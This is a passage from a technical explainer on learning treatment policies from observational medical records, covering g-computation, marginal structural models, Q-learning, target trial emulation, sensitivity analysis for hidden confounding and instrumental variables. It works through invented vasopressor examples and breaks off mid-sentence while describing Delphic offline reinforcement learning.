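Suppose the outcome model ignores severity and predicts 62.5% survival for anyone treated and 85% for anyone untreated. Using only these predictions, the estimated survival rate from treating only severe patients is 73.75%, no better than the clinicians' rate. However, treated severe patients survived 2.5 points less often than predicted, and untreated mild patients survived 5 points more often. With correct propensities, weighting makes each group represent 1,000 patients, so the correction is −25 + 50 = 25 survivors out of 2,000, or 1.25 points. This raises the estimate to 75%.

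Suppose instead that the outcome model is right, but the propensity model assigns every patient a 50% chance of treatment. Weighting alone would count each of the 1,350 survivors twice and give a survival rate of 135%. The doubly robust formula applies the faulty weights only to the prediction errors, which average zero within each group, so the estimate remains 75%. If both models are wrong in these ways, the result is 76%, which is close to 75% only by luck. A hidden confounder would be missing from both models, so double robustness does not protect against it.

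A policy learner can use these estimates in two ways. Wang and Tom call a method indirect if it models outcomes and then chooses the treatment with the better predicted outcome for each patient. A direct method starts with a set of candidate rules, such as "treat if blood pressure is below c", estimates the value of the rule for each c, and selects the one with the highest value. The direct method depends less on a detailed outcome model but cannot find a policy outside the chosen set.

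### When treatment changes the reasons for later treatment

Clinicians in intensive care revise treatment as the patient changes. A dynamic treatment regime is a policy for a series of treatment decisions. At each decision, a rule takes the patient's history and returns a treatment. The history H_t contains all measurements up to decision t and all earlier treatments. The three assumptions now have to hold at every decision, given that history. *Q- and A-Learning Methods for Estimating Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2012) shows that, if they do, the distribution of the recorded data is enough to find the best regime.

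A series of decisions brings a new difficulty, called treatment-confounder feedback. In another invented example, clinicians gave a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, to half of 2,000 patients in the morning, effectively at random. By midday, 20% of the patients who had the morning dose had low blood pressure, compared with 60% of those who hadn't. In the evening, clinicians gave the drug to 75% of patients with low pressure and 25% of those with normal pressure.

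| Morning dose | Midday pressure | Survived with evening dose | Survived without evening dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Low | 90 of 150 (60%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Yes | Normal | 160 of 200 (80%) | 540 of 600 (90%) |
| No | Low | 270 of 450 (60%) | 60 of 150 (40%) |
| No | Normal | 80 of 100 (80%) | 270 of 300 (90%) |

The morning dose affects midday pressure, which clinicians then use to choose the evening dose. An ordinary regression of survival on both doses gives wrong estimates whether or not it includes pressure.

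The morning dose works by preventing low pressure. If nobody received an evening dose, 80% of patients would survive with the morning dose and 60% without it. But if the regression includes pressure, it compares patients with the same pressure. Their survival is identical with and without the morning dose, so the dose appears to have no effect.

If the regression leaves pressure out, the evening dose looks harmful, because clinicians gave it mostly to patients with low pressure. Among patients who had no morning dose, 64% survived with the evening dose and 73% without it. Yet giving the evening dose to all of these patients, rather than none, would raise survival from 60% to 68%.

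Holding pressure fixed can cause a further error, which *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* describes as collider bias. Suppose unrecorded frailty lowers both pressure and survival. Patients with low pressure despite the drug will then tend to be frailer than patients with low pressure without it. A comparison at equal pressure would make the drug look harmful, even though frailty did not influence who received it.

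Feedback is common in medicine. In studies of zidovudine, an early HIV drug, the count of CD4 immune cells predicted both treatment and survival, and earlier doses of the drug had changed the count. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* gives this example and a similar one for methotrexate in rheumatoid arthritis, where the confounder is how disabled the patient is. Smit and colleagues found 17 intensive-care studies that reported estimates with and without a correction for feedback. The correction reversed the direction of the estimated effect in three studies, moved it further from zero in two and closer to zero in eight, and barely changed it in four.

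### G-computation

The epidemiologist James Robins published a solution in 1986, the g-formula. For fixed morning and evening treatments a₁ and a₂, and midday pressure L, it is:

E[Y^(a₁,a₂)] = Σ_l P(L = l | A₁ = a₁) E[Y | A₁ = a₁, L = l, A₂ = a₂]

The formula adjusts for pressure when comparing evening treatments, then averages over the pressures that the morning dose would produce, so it includes the benefit the morning dose has through its effect on pressure. The same formula can evaluate a dynamic regime if a₂ is replaced with the treatment the regime assigns at pressure l. For "give the morning dose, then an evening dose only if pressure is low", the result is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 90% = 84%.

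| Policy | Survival |
|---|---|
| No doses | 60% |
| Evening dose only | 68% |
| No morning dose, evening dose if pressure is low | 72% |
| Clinicians | 74.5% |
| Both doses | 76% |
| Morning dose only | 80% |
| Morning dose, evening dose if pressure is low | 84% |

With many variables and decisions, the sum is too large to write out, so researchers use g-computation. They fit one set of models for how each measurement depends on the patient's history and another for the outcome. They then simulate patients forward in time, drawing new measurements from the models and applying the policy's treatment at each step, and average the predicted outcomes. *G-formula with multiple imputation for causal inference with incomplete data* notes that researchers usually measure the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which repeats the whole procedure on resampled patients.

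*PROTECT-Preterm*, a 2026 study protocol, describes a plan to use the method on probiotic strategies for very premature babies. Earlier probiotics may affect a baby's condition and therefore later treatment. The protocol also lists correctly specified regression models as an assumption, because an error in one simulated measurement carries forward into everything simulated after it.

Evaluating a rule that responds to measurements can require more information from the records than evaluating a fixed schedule. Hernán and Robins describe a case that can be adapted to this example. Suppose pressure is only a marker, with no effect on survival, and a hidden factor influenced both the morning dose and midday pressure. We can still estimate the value of "both doses for everyone" from the records, but not the value of "evening dose if pressure is low", because the records no longer show how often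 patients would receive the evening dose under that rule.

### Marginal structural models

Weighting also extends to a series. Each patient's weight is the inverse of the probability of their whole sequence of treatments, built up one decision at a time:

w = Π_t 1 / P(A_t | H_t)

A patient who had the morning dose (probability 0.5), then low pressure, then no evening dose (probability 0.25) has a weight of 1/(0.5 × 0.25) = 8. In the weighted population, low pressure no longer makes an evening dose more likely, so pressure is no longer a confounder. The analyst can then regress survival on the doses alone, without holding pressure fixed, which would remove the part of the morning dose's effect that acts through pressure.

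The regression is called a marginal structural model. It is "structural" because it describes potential outcomes and "marginal" because it averages over measurements such as pressure. For "morning dose only", the 50 patients with low pressure count as 400, of whom 160 survive, and the 600 with normal pressure count as 1,600, of whom 1,440 survive. In total, 1,600 of 2,000 survive, or 80%, which matches the g-formula's result. With dozens of decisions, a simpler model might relate survival to the total number of doses.

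To evaluate a dynamic regime, the analyst keeps the patients whose treatments all agreed with it and weights them in the same way. For the best regime in the table, the 90 and 540 survivors who qualify each have a weight of 8/3, so together they count as 1,680 survivors, or 84%. A weakness of the method is that it multiplies probabilities, so over many decisions a few patients can end up with enormous weights.

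### Q-learning

G-computation and weighting estimate the value of a policy that somebody has proposed. With two decisions it is easy to list the candidates, but the number of possible regimes grows very quickly with the number of decisions. Q-learning finds the best one by working backwards from the last decision, where only one choice remains. For decisions 1 to K, define:

Q_K(h, a) = E[Y | H_K = h, A_K = a]

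V_j(h) = maxₐ Q_j(h, a)

Q_j(h, a) = E[V_{j+1}(H_{j+1}) | H_j = h, A_j = a], for j = K − 1, …, 1

Q_j(h, a) is the expected outcome for a patient with history h who receives treatment a now and the best available treatment at every later decision. V_j(h) is the expected outcome if the present choice is also the best one. The algorithm is:

1. Fit a regression of the final outcome on the history and treatment at the last decision.
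2. For each patient, find the treatment with the highest predicted outcome and record that prediction.
3. Go back one decision and fit a regression of the recorded predictions on the history and treatment at that point.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the first decision.

In the vasopressor records, the evening regression predicts better outcomes with the drug at low pressure (60% against 40%) and without it at normal pressure (90% against 80%). Q-learning therefore records a prediction of 60% for every patient with low pressure and 90% for every patient with normal pressure, whatever the clinicians did that evening. In the morning, giving the dose has a value of 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 90% = 84%, and withholding it has a value of 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 90% = 72%. Q-learning has found the 84% regime without testing the others one by one.

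Wang and Tom point out that the maximum in this recursion can make a linear regression wrong for the morning decision even when it is right for the evening one. If survival follows a straight line in blood pressure under each evening treatment, survival under the better treatment bends where the two lines cross, and a linear regression can't fit that bend. More flexible models reduce the problem. A-learning, short for advantage learning, models only the difference in outcome between treatments, which is enough to choose between them. However, it also needs a model of the propensities.

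Errors in later regressions also carry over to earlier ones, which use the later predictions as training data. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Doubly Debiased Longitudinal Effect Estimation with ICE G-Computation*, study this problem in a backward form of g-computation. It follows the same recursion as Q-learning but uses a fixed series of treatments instead of maximizing over treatments at each step. A doubly robust correction at every step gives a consistent estimate as long as either the outcome model or the propensity model is right at each decision. But these corrections multiply inverse propensities and can become unstable. Chen and colleagues therefore use them only to train the outcome models, then apply a more stable correction to the final estimate.

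### From treatment regimes to offline reinforcement learning

Wang and Tom credit Susan Murphy (2003) and Robins (2004) with pioneering work on optimal dynamic treatment regimes. Meanwhile, computer scientists had developed reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy for a series of decisions from rewards, usually by trial and error. Offline reinforcement learning learns the policy from stored data alone. In medical use, the state is the patient's recorded condition, the action is the treatment and the reward is the outcome.

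Smit and colleagues argue that the two fields perform the same task under the same assumptions, although their different vocabularies make this hard to see. They note that Q-learning is algebraically equivalent to g-estimation, one of Robins's methods, under certain conditions. In their review, 61% of the studies used Robins's family of methods and 39% used reinforcement learning. The reinforcement-learning studies tended to include more patients but more often left the causal assumptions unmentioned.

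Backward induction needs a last decision to start from, which is awkward for a chronic disease or a stay of unknown length. *Policy Learning for Individualized Treatment Regimes on Infinite Time Horizon* (2023) traces the usual alternative to Watkins and Dayan (1992). A single function Q covers all times and satisfies:

Q(s, a) = E[R + γ max_a′ Q(S′, a′) | S = s, A = a]

R is the immediate reward, S′ is the next state, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The algorithm starts with a guess for Q, computes the right-hand side from the data, uses the result as the new guess, and repeats this until the values converge.

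This equation relies on the Markov assumption that, given the present state and action, the earlier history does not help to predict the next state or the reward. The assumption lets one rule apply at every hour, so every hour of every patient's stay provides data for the same function. But the records can satisfy this assumption and still be confounded. Suppose patients have brief bleeds that nobody records, each unrelated to the last. A bleed prompts clinicians to give more vasopressor and also lowers blood pressure an hour later. The drug will then appear to lower blood pressure, even though the recorded pressures and doses can satisfy the Markov assumption.

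The Markov assumption can also create confounding that using the full records would have avoided. A patient whose blood pressure is normal after six hours on a high dose is sicker than one whose blood pressure is normal without any drug, and clinicians treat the two differently. If the state contains only the current blood pressure, the model omits a confounder that the hospital recorded. In *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Zhao (2026) therefore warns researchers not to treat a Markov model as proof that they have dealt with confounding.

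### Designing the analysis like a trial

All these formulas assume a table in which each row lists a patient's characteristics, treatment and outcome in the right order. Mistakes in building that table can distort the results as much as confounding. Target trial emulation is a way to prevent them. Researchers first write the protocol of the randomised trial they would ideally have run, including who is eligible, which strategies it compares, when follow-up starts and which outcome counts. They then reproduce each part as closely as the records allow. In a trial, a patient becomes eligible, is assigned a strategy and enters follow-up at almost the same moment, called time zero. Records don't mark this moment, so the analyst has to define it.

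Hansford, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies*, use lung cancer surgery to show how grouping patients by the treatment they eventually received can bias a comparison. In their example, an analyst compares surgery within six months of diagnosis with no surgery. Anyone who died in the second month while waiting for an operation is put in the "no surgery" group, while everyone in the surgery group lived long enough to have it. The waiting period is called immortal time, and it makes surgery look better than it is.

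The resulting bias can be large. In an analysis of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer described by Hansford and colleagues, the flawed design gave a hazard ratio of 0.56, meaning that the death rate was 44% lower with treatment. Emulating a trial with the same data gave 1.12, with a confidence interval that included 1 (no effect). For colon cancer, the flawed design gave a hazard ratio of 3.33 for a shorter course of chemotherapy, meaning that the death rate was more than three times as high as with the longer course. The corrected ratio was 0.96, the same as in the actual trial, though the emulation's confidence interval was wide. A policy learner trained on data prepared with the flawed design would have recommended the longer course.

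One remedy is to put a copy of each patient's record into every group compatible with what was known at time zero. The analyst stops following a copy when the patient's treatment departs from that group's strategy, and weights the remaining copies to make up for those removed. This is called the clone-censor-weight approach and is unrelated to behaviour cloning.

Another common mistake is to include patients who were already taking the drug when follow-up began. Patients it harmed early have already died or stopped taking it, so the remaining users look healthy. An observational study of hormone therapy found less heart disease among users, but a later trial found more among women assigned to start it. Researchers then reanalysed the observational data, comparing women who started the therapy with women who did not, and found an increased risk similar to the trial's.

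Gutman and colleagues apply the idea to recommendation models. They ask developers to specify one decision, made at a definite point in the clinical routine, and to use only information available before it. This rule would exclude the drug-level test that a clinician orders after choosing the drug. It also helps developers find confounders, because only what clinicians could have known at that point can have influenced their choice.

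Emulation does not remove confounding, but researchers can compare its results with those of real trials. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, collected 106 pairs of trials and their emulations. The correlation between the effect estimates was 0.58 overall and 0.83 among the 62 pairs in which the emulation closely matched the trial's design. The two results differed by no more than chance would explain in 87% of the close pairs and, by subtraction, in 68% of the other 44. This is encouraging for questions such as which of two drugs works better on average, but less so for hospital policies, because emulations of treatments started in hospital could not count as close and only two of the pairs concerned intensive care.

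### Choosing the outcome

Every method in this section maximises the average of Y, which somebody has to choose. In the vasopressor example, a hospital might choose normal blood pressure the next morning, because it is available within hours and recorded for everyone. If more drug always raises the chance of normal pressure, the learned policy would give every patient both doses. Survival would be 76%, compared with 84% under the policy learned from survival.

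Of the 31 reinforcement-learning studies that Smit and colleagues reviewed, 11 used death as the main outcome, 13 used a combination of measures, and six rewarded keeping a clinical measurement within a target range. Death matters to patients, but it is a sparse signal. Zhao notes that other rewards also have problems. A model that minimises length of stay can learn to discharge patients too early, and rewarding adherence (taking medicine as prescribed) does not account for whether the medicine helps.

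Combining several outcomes into one reward requires weights, which set, for example, how many days on a ventilator are as bad as a given increase in the risk of death. Records of treatments and outcomes do not contain these weights. Zhao recommends repeating the analysis with different weights and reporting the comparison as a main result. If small changes in the weights produce very different policies, the study has exposed a problem with its objective and has not found a best treatment. Zhao also argues that developers should not represent absolute medical prohibitions only as large penalties in the reward, because a policy that violates a prohibition can still earn the highest total reward if it gains enough elsewhere.

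## What if the reason for a decision was never recorded?

Adjustment, weighting and Q-learning all need records of every confounder. Suppose again that the clinicians in the invented records never wrote severity down. The records then show only that 62.5% of treated patients and 85% of untreated patients survived. A model that learns from these outcomes will recommend treating nobody, and if clinicians followed that advice, 65% of patients would survive. The clone, which ignores outcomes and treats a random half of all patients, would do better, with 68.75% of patients surviving.

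The same records could come from two worlds. In one, all patients are alike and treatment cuts survival from 85% to 62.5%. In the other, patients differ in severity as in the full table, and treating everyone raises survival from 65% to 72.5%. *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (Pace, Yèche and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar pair of worlds to show that identical data can imply different best actions. Records from more patients on the same ward would not show which world is the real one but, as Gutman and colleagues point out, measuring the missing factor might.

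### What decides which method loses more

A clone loses whatever clinicians gained by matching treatment to the hidden factor. Clinicians treated severe patients at a rate 40 points above the clone's 50%, and mild patients at a rate 40 points below it. Treatment raises survival by 20 points in severe cases and lowers it by 5 in mild ones, so matching raised overall survival by 0.5 × 0.4 × 20 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 5 = 5 points, from the clone's 68.75% to the clinicians' 73.75%.

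The outcome learner's loss depends on whether the hidden factor distorts the comparison enough to reverse it. The distortion is larger when the factor influences treatment more strongly or predicts survival more strongly. In the original records, the true average effect is +7.5 points and the distortion is −30. The table below shows the effect of changing one feature of the example at a time, with severity always unrecorded.

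| Version of the example | Survival among treated / untreated | Clinicians | Clone | Outcome learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.5% / 85% | 73.75% | 68.75% | 65% |
| Clinicians treat 55% of severe and 45% of mild patients | 71.25% / 67.5% | 69.4% | 68.75% | 72.5% |
| Severity predicts survival only weakly | 78% / 64.5% | 71.25% | 66.25% | 70% |
| Severity predicts survival but not the treatment's effect | 52.5% / 85% | 68.75% | 68.75% | 65% |

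In the second row, clinicians' treatment depends much less on severity. The crude comparison then has the right sign, and the learner treats everyone and does better than both the clone and the clinicians. The third row keeps the original treatment rates and effects but sets survival without treatment at 60% for severe patients and 65% for mild ones, and the learner again does better than the clone. In the last row, treatment adds 7.5 points for everybody, so knowing severity doesn't help in choosing a treatment, and the clone loses nothing without it. But the clinicians' decisions still depended on severity, which badly distorts the learner's estimate of the treatment's effect.

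Pace and colleagues found a crossover of this kind in hospital data. They used records of more than 33,000 intensive care stays to learn policies for giving vasopressors and fluids, with a reward for avoiding circulatory failure. They hid selected variables from the models but used them when estimating each policy's value. With nothing hidden, conservative Q-learning, a standard form of offline reinforcement learning, scored 68.2 and a clone scored 65.4. With the neurological diagnosis hidden, Q-learning scored 59.6 and the clone scored 61.8.

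Q-learning led in every test where the hidden variable changed the probability of a treatment by a factor of about eight or less. Where the factor was above eleven, the clone led in six of seven tests, by at most 2.2 points. A second offline method trailed the clone in all of them, so the choice of algorithm mattered too. The scoring could restore only variables in the database, so unrecorded confounders may have affected every score.

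### How much hidden confounding would overturn a result?

Sensitivity analysis calculates how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change a conclusion. For policy learning, a common starting point is the marginal sensitivity model, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan introduced. It compares two propensities. One, e(x), is the probability of treatment given the recorded characteristics. The other, e(x, u), also takes the hidden factor u into account. The model assumes a limit Γ (gamma) on how far apart their odds can be:

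1/Γ ≤ [e(x, u) / (1 − e(x, u))] ÷ [e(x) / (1 − e(x))] ≤ Γ

A Γ of 1 means the hidden factor makes no difference to treatment. In the invented records, e(x) is 0.5, or odds of 1. Clinicians treated severe patients with probability 0.9, or odds of 9, and mild patients with probability 0.1, or odds of 1/9. Each group's odds differ from the overall odds by a factor of 9, so severity has a Γ of 9.

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, turn this limit into a range for each patient's weight. If the ordinary inverse propensity weight is w, the correct weight lies between 1 + (w − 1)/Γ and 1 + Γ(w − 1). Every patient here has w = 2, so with Γ = 2 the range is 1.5 to 3. To find the highest survival that treating everyone could produce, the analyst gives each treated survivor the largest weight and each treated patient who died the smallest, then divides by the total weight:

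(625 × 3) / (625 × 3 + 375 × 1.5) = 76.9%

Dividing by the total weight, called self-normalisation, keeps the bound between 0 and 100%. Swapping the large and small weights gives the lowest possible survival.

| Γ | Survival if everyone is treated | Survival if no one is treated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% | 85% |
| 1.5 | 52.6% to 71.4% | 79.1% to 89.5% |
| 2 | 45.5% to 76.9% | 73.9% to 91.9% |
| 9 | 15.6% to 93.75% | 38.6% to 98.1% |

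At Γ = 1.5, treatment looks harmful even in the most favourable case. At Γ = 2, the ranges overlap. They first touch at about Γ = 1.84, the square root of the crude odds ratio for death (3.4). A hidden factor of that strength would move the probability of treatment from 50% to 65% for some patients and 35% for others, and a doctor's impression at the bedside could easily have that large an effect. The true values, 72.5% and 65%, fall within the ranges for Γ = 9, but those ranges are too wide to support any recommendation.

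Self-normalised bounds are somewhat wider than necessary because the calculation above allows weights that do not add up to the correct total. Correct weights for the 1,000 treated patients must add up to the whole population of 2,000. *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing* (2021) gives a practical way to calculate sharp bounds, the narrowest that the data and the chosen Γ allow. In this example, enforcing the correct total raises the threshold from 1.84 to 2.5, which is still far below 9.

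Another common definition of Γ, from the statistician Paul Rosenbaum, compares two patients with identical records instead of comparing one patient with the average. A severe patient's odds of treatment are 81 times a mild patient's, so the same confounder has a Γ of 81 by this definition. A reader needs to know which definition a study used before judging whether its Γ is large.

Nobody can estimate Γ from the records, because they don't include the hidden factor. Kallus and Zhou describe a less arbitrary way to choose it, though it still relies on judgement. Analysts measure how much a recorded variable such as age changes the odds of treatment, then ask clinicians whether they rely on anything unrecorded that matters as much.

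### E-values

The marginal sensitivity model limits how strongly a hidden factor affects treatment but allows it any relation to the outcome. An E-value takes both links into account. It rests on a result that Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, proved for any number of hidden confounders of any type. Let RR_EU be the largest ratio by which a level of the hidden factor is more common in one treatment group than the other, and RR_UD the largest ratio by which the factor raises the risk of the outcome within a treatment group. Confounding can then change the observed risk ratio by at most:

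B = (RR_EU × RR_UD) / (RR_EU + RR_UD − 1)

VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, set the two ratios equal and solve for the value at which B would account for the entire observed risk ratio RR:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

In the invented records, 37.5% of treated patients and 15% of untreated patients died, so the risk ratio is 2.5. The E-value is 2.5 + √(2.5 × 1.5), or about 4.4. A hidden factor could explain the whole difference if it were associated with treatment and with death by a risk ratio of about 4.4 each. If one association were weaker, the other would have to be stronger.

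Severity passes this test easily. Severe illness was nine times as common among treated patients, and it multiplied the risk of death by six among untreated patients. B is therefore 54/14, or about 3.86, and the true risk ratio could be as low as 2.5/3.86 = 0.65. The actual ratio is 0.79 (27.5% mortality if everyone is treated, 35% if no one is), so treatment lowers mortality on average.

VanderWeele and Ding use the example of a study in which formula-fed infants were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infection as breastfed infants. The investigators adjusted for family income and education but not for smoking. The E-value is 7.2 for the estimate and 3.0 for the lower end of the confidence interval. If smoking quadrupled the risk of death and were twice as common among mothers who did not breastfeed, B would be 1.6 and the risk ratio would still be at least 2.4.

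How reassuring an E-value is depends on what the study has already adjusted for. A value of 2.5 is more reassuring in a study that controlled for income, occupation and education than in one that recorded only whether the mother went to college, because any remaining confounder would have to act independently of all those factors. The calculation is designed for risk ratios, so when the outcome is common, *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* recommends taking the square root of an odds ratio first. The crude odds ratio of 3.4 would then give an E-value of 3.1 instead of 4.4.

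### Changing practice only when the gain is secure

Kallus and Zhou build sensitivity analysis into the learning itself. They start from a baseline policy π₀, such as the current standard of care, and look for the policy whose improvement over it is largest in the worst case that Γ allows. With survival as the outcome, the objective is:

max over π of min over allowed weights W of [V(π; W) − V(π₀; W)]

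If the candidate policies include the baseline, the result is never negative, because keeping the baseline gives an improvement of zero. The method therefore departs from current practice only for changes that help under every allowed pattern of confounding. Kallus and Zhou prove that if Γ is at least as large as the real confounding, the learned policy will do no worse than the baseline, apart from a statistical error that shrinks as the sample grows.

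Suppose the standard of care in the invented example is to treat everyone. At Γ = 1.5, withholding treatment appears to raise survival by at least 7.6 points, so the method switches to withholding it, and survival falls from 72.5% to 65%. At Γ = 2, withholding treatment lowers survival by 3 points in the worst case, so the method keeps the standard of care. The baseline matters as much as Γ. If the standard had been to treat no one, the method would have kept that policy at every Γ, because the worst-case estimate of treatment's benefit from the records is never positive.

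The baseline must also be a rule that uses only recorded characteristics, and clinicians who judge severity at the bedside do not follow such a rule. A policy guaranteed to do no worse than treating everyone, or than treating half of all patients, may therefore still do worse than the clinicians' 73.75%.

Kallus and Zhou tested the method on data from the Women's Health Initiative, which studied hormone therapy both in a trial and in women who had chosen whether to take it. They learned policies from 48,458 women in the observational part and evaluated them on 13,594 women in the trial. The outcome was blood pressure, with an artificial bonus for treatment to represent its other benefits. With a moderate bonus, the policies that assumed no hidden confounders did worse than treating nobody, while the robust policy did better than treating nobody for some values of Γ. With a large bonus, almost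 everyone should have been treated, and the robust policy was too cautious, so the policies that assumed no hidden confounders did better.

Kallus and Zhou also describe a less pessimistic version that limits the total distortion across patients. It suits cases where clinicians usually follow the record and make exceptions for a few patients.

Other researchers maximise a policy's worst-case value rather than its worst-case improvement over a baseline. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) shows that the two objectives select the same policy when there is no hidden confounding but can select different ones when there is. In the invented records at Γ = 9, survival could be as low as 15.6% if everyone were treated and 38.6% if no one were, so maximising the worst-case value means treating no one. Maximising the worst-case improvement over a baseline of treating everyone means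 keeping the baseline, which is the better choice here. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) replaces Kallus and Zhou's bounds with sharp ones and uses the data more efficiently. In its simulations, only the new estimator remained robust as confounding grew.

### Hidden reasons in a series of decisions

Even a little hidden confounding compounds over repeated decisions. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which treatment has no effect. Half the patients have a hidden advantage and will do well with or without treatment, and the other half will do badly. At each decision, clinicians treat patients in the first group with probability 60% and those in the second with probability 40%. Among patients treated ten times in a row, those with the advantage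 outnumber the others by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. An analyst would estimate a 98% success rate for always treating and 2% for never treating, and even unlimited data would not correct the error.

Namkoong and colleagues conclude that such evaluations are almost always open to doubt when hidden factors can affect every decision. They obtain useful bounds by assuming that hidden factors affect only one decision, at a known time. In their sepsis example, an unrecorded condition such as undiagnosed heart failure may affect whether doctors give antibiotics promptly when a patient arrives. They assume that the team then follows standard protocols based on recorded measurements.

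A simulation compared two policies that differed only in whether they gave antibiotics at the start. A simple bound, which shifts every weight by the full factor Γ, could certify the advantage of antibiotics only up to Γ = 1.75 on Rosenbaum's scale. A tighter bound, which also requires the probabilities of all possible outcomes to sum to one, certified it up to 5.6. The simulated confounding had a Γ of 5, so only the tighter bound was informative. Whether only one decision is confounded in a real intensive care unit is a clinical question, and a team that keeps reassessing a patient at the bedside will often violate that assumption.

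*Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) derives bounds for treatment that continues indefinitely and tests them on an artificial grid task. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) addresses both hidden confounders and a change of population, because a policy learned in one hospital may need correcting for both before another hospital can use it.

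### Doctors' preferences as an instrument

Some methods use an additional source of information to estimate the effect itself, and each requires an extra assumption. One such source is an instrument, which is something that changes which treatment patients receive but is otherwise unrelated to their outcomes. A common instrument is the doctor's preference, because some doctors prescribe a drug more readily than others, and patients often see a particular doctor for reasons unrelated to their illness.

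Suppose two doctors treated the 2,000 patients in the invented records, and each saw 500 severe and 500 mild cases. The cautious doctor treated 400 severe patients and no mild ones, and 73% of this doctor's patients survived. The other doctor treated all 500 severe patients and 100 mild ones, and 74.5% survived. Treatment was 20 points more common with the second doctor, and survival was 1.5 points higher. The estimated effect is:

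(74.5% − 73%) / (60% − 40%) = 7.5 percentage points

This is the true average effect, calculated without any record of severity. A model that used it would treat everyone and achieve 72.5%, better than the clone.

The calculation fails if the second doctor receives sicker patients or is better at something else that affects survival. It also assumes that the other doctor would treat every patient the cautious doctor would treat. Even then, the estimate applies only to patients whose treatment depends on which doctor they see. If the doctors had agreed about severe patients and differed only about mild ones, the result would have been −5 points. A policy that applied this result to everyone would have withheld treatment from the severe patients whom treatment helps.

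Records rarely state a doctor's preference, so researchers infer it from earlier prescriptions, as *Reading and conducting instrumental variable studies* explains. *Triangulating Instrumental Variable, confounder adjustment and difference-in-difference methods for comparative effectiveness research* uses this approach to compare two classes of diabetes drug. It treats each provider's most recent prescription as their preference for the next patient, and compares the instrumental variable results with those of methods that rely on different assumptions.

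A weak instrument magnifies small errors. If the second doctor's patients were slightly healthier, and this raised their survival by half a point, the estimate above would be wrong by 2.5 points. If the doctors' treatment rates had differed by 2 points instead of 20, the same imbalance would have caused an error of 25 points. The problem is harder with a series of treatments, because the instruments must shift each treatment separately from the others. *Evaluating the Strength of Instrumental Variables* adapts tests of instrument strength to this case, with prescribing preferences as its motivating example.

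### Proxies and clinical notes

A proxy is a recorded variable that carries information about a hidden confounder. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) simulates a drug whose best dose depends on a patient's unrecorded sensitivity. As confounding became stronger, a policy that used a proxy for sensitivity kept a high reward, while one that ignored the proxy got worse.

However, adjusting for a proxy as if it were the confounder may not be enough. Suppose a nurse's note in the invented records classified severity correctly for 90% of patients, whether or not they were treated. Among patients marked severe, 60.3% of the treated and 65% of the untreated survived. The learner would still withhold treatment from patients marked severe, although treating them all would raise their survival by 17.5 points. Treatment looks harmful because the note's errors place many mild cases among the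 untreated patients marked severe.

An analyst who knew that the note was right 90% of the time could do better. The note marks 820 of the 1,000 treated patients as severe, so 900 must truly be severe (0.9 × 900 + 0.1 × 100 = 820). The analyst can recover the numbers of survivors in the same way. This works only if the error rate is known and, among patients with the same true severity, is unrelated to treatment or survival. In their comparison of methods, Pace and colleagues say that, in general, the analyst must be able to recover the distribution of the hidden confounder from the data.

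Clinical notes are a promising source of proxies because doctors often write information there that they do not enter as a code. Kallus and Zhou point out that insurance claims usually lack the notes on severity that may drive a treatment decision. Most methods for adjusting for large numbers of proxies need structured data, so *Natural language processing for scalable feature engineering and ultra-high-dimensional confounding adjustment* uses language processing to turn notes into structured variables. The method can recover only what somebody wrote down before the treatment decision.

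*Mitigating Hidden Confounding by Progressive Confounder Imputation via Large Language Models* (2025) uses a language model to name a plausible missing confounder and then generate a value of it for each patient from the recorded characteristics, treatment and outcome. The model also fills in the outcome each patient would have had under the other treatment. A statistical test on these completed outcomes determines whether to generate another confounder. The paper reports better estimates of treatment effects across several datasets.

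The procedure adds no new measurement of the patients. In the paper's illustration, the language model infers low income from a missed operation or a poor recovery, then uses income to explain who had surgery and who recovered. A model may well have learned that doctors treat sicker patients first, which helps researchers decide which confounders to look for but doesn't show which of the 2,000 patients were severely ill. The test has a similar weakness, because it relies on outcomes that the same model supplied.

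Language models may be more useful for suggesting what to measure. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026) evaluates them on calculating and interpreting E-values and on proposing confounders that a study may have missed.

### Negative controls

A negative control is a comparison in which the true effect should be zero. If an analysis still finds an effect, something other than the treatment must be producing it. In the invented records, treatment cannot change a blood test taken the day before, so a large difference in that test between treated and untreated patients would suggest that one group was sicker from the start.

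*The association of herpes zoster and influenza vaccinations* uses a control of this kind in a study of shingles vaccination and dementia. People who accept vaccines may be healthier or more careful in other ways, so the researchers repeated the whole analysis with influenza vaccination in place of shingles vaccination. If those differences explained the result, influenza vaccination should show a similar association with dementia.

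This check works only if the control shares the main comparison's hidden confounders and has no effect of its own on the outcome. If influenza vaccination itself lowered the risk of dementia, an association between them would not prove confounding. Finding no association is evidence only against confounders that the two comparisons share.

### Penalising disagreement between possible worlds

Pace and colleagues' own method, Delphic offline reinforcement learning, does not try to identify the hidden confounder. It trains several models of the world. Each contains a possible distribution for the hidden factor, a version of the clinicians' policy that depends on it, and an estimate of how patients fare. All the models have to fit the records, but they may disagree about what a new policy would achieve. The method measures this disagreement as the variance of the estimated values across worlds,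 and subtracts a multiple of it during Q-learning:

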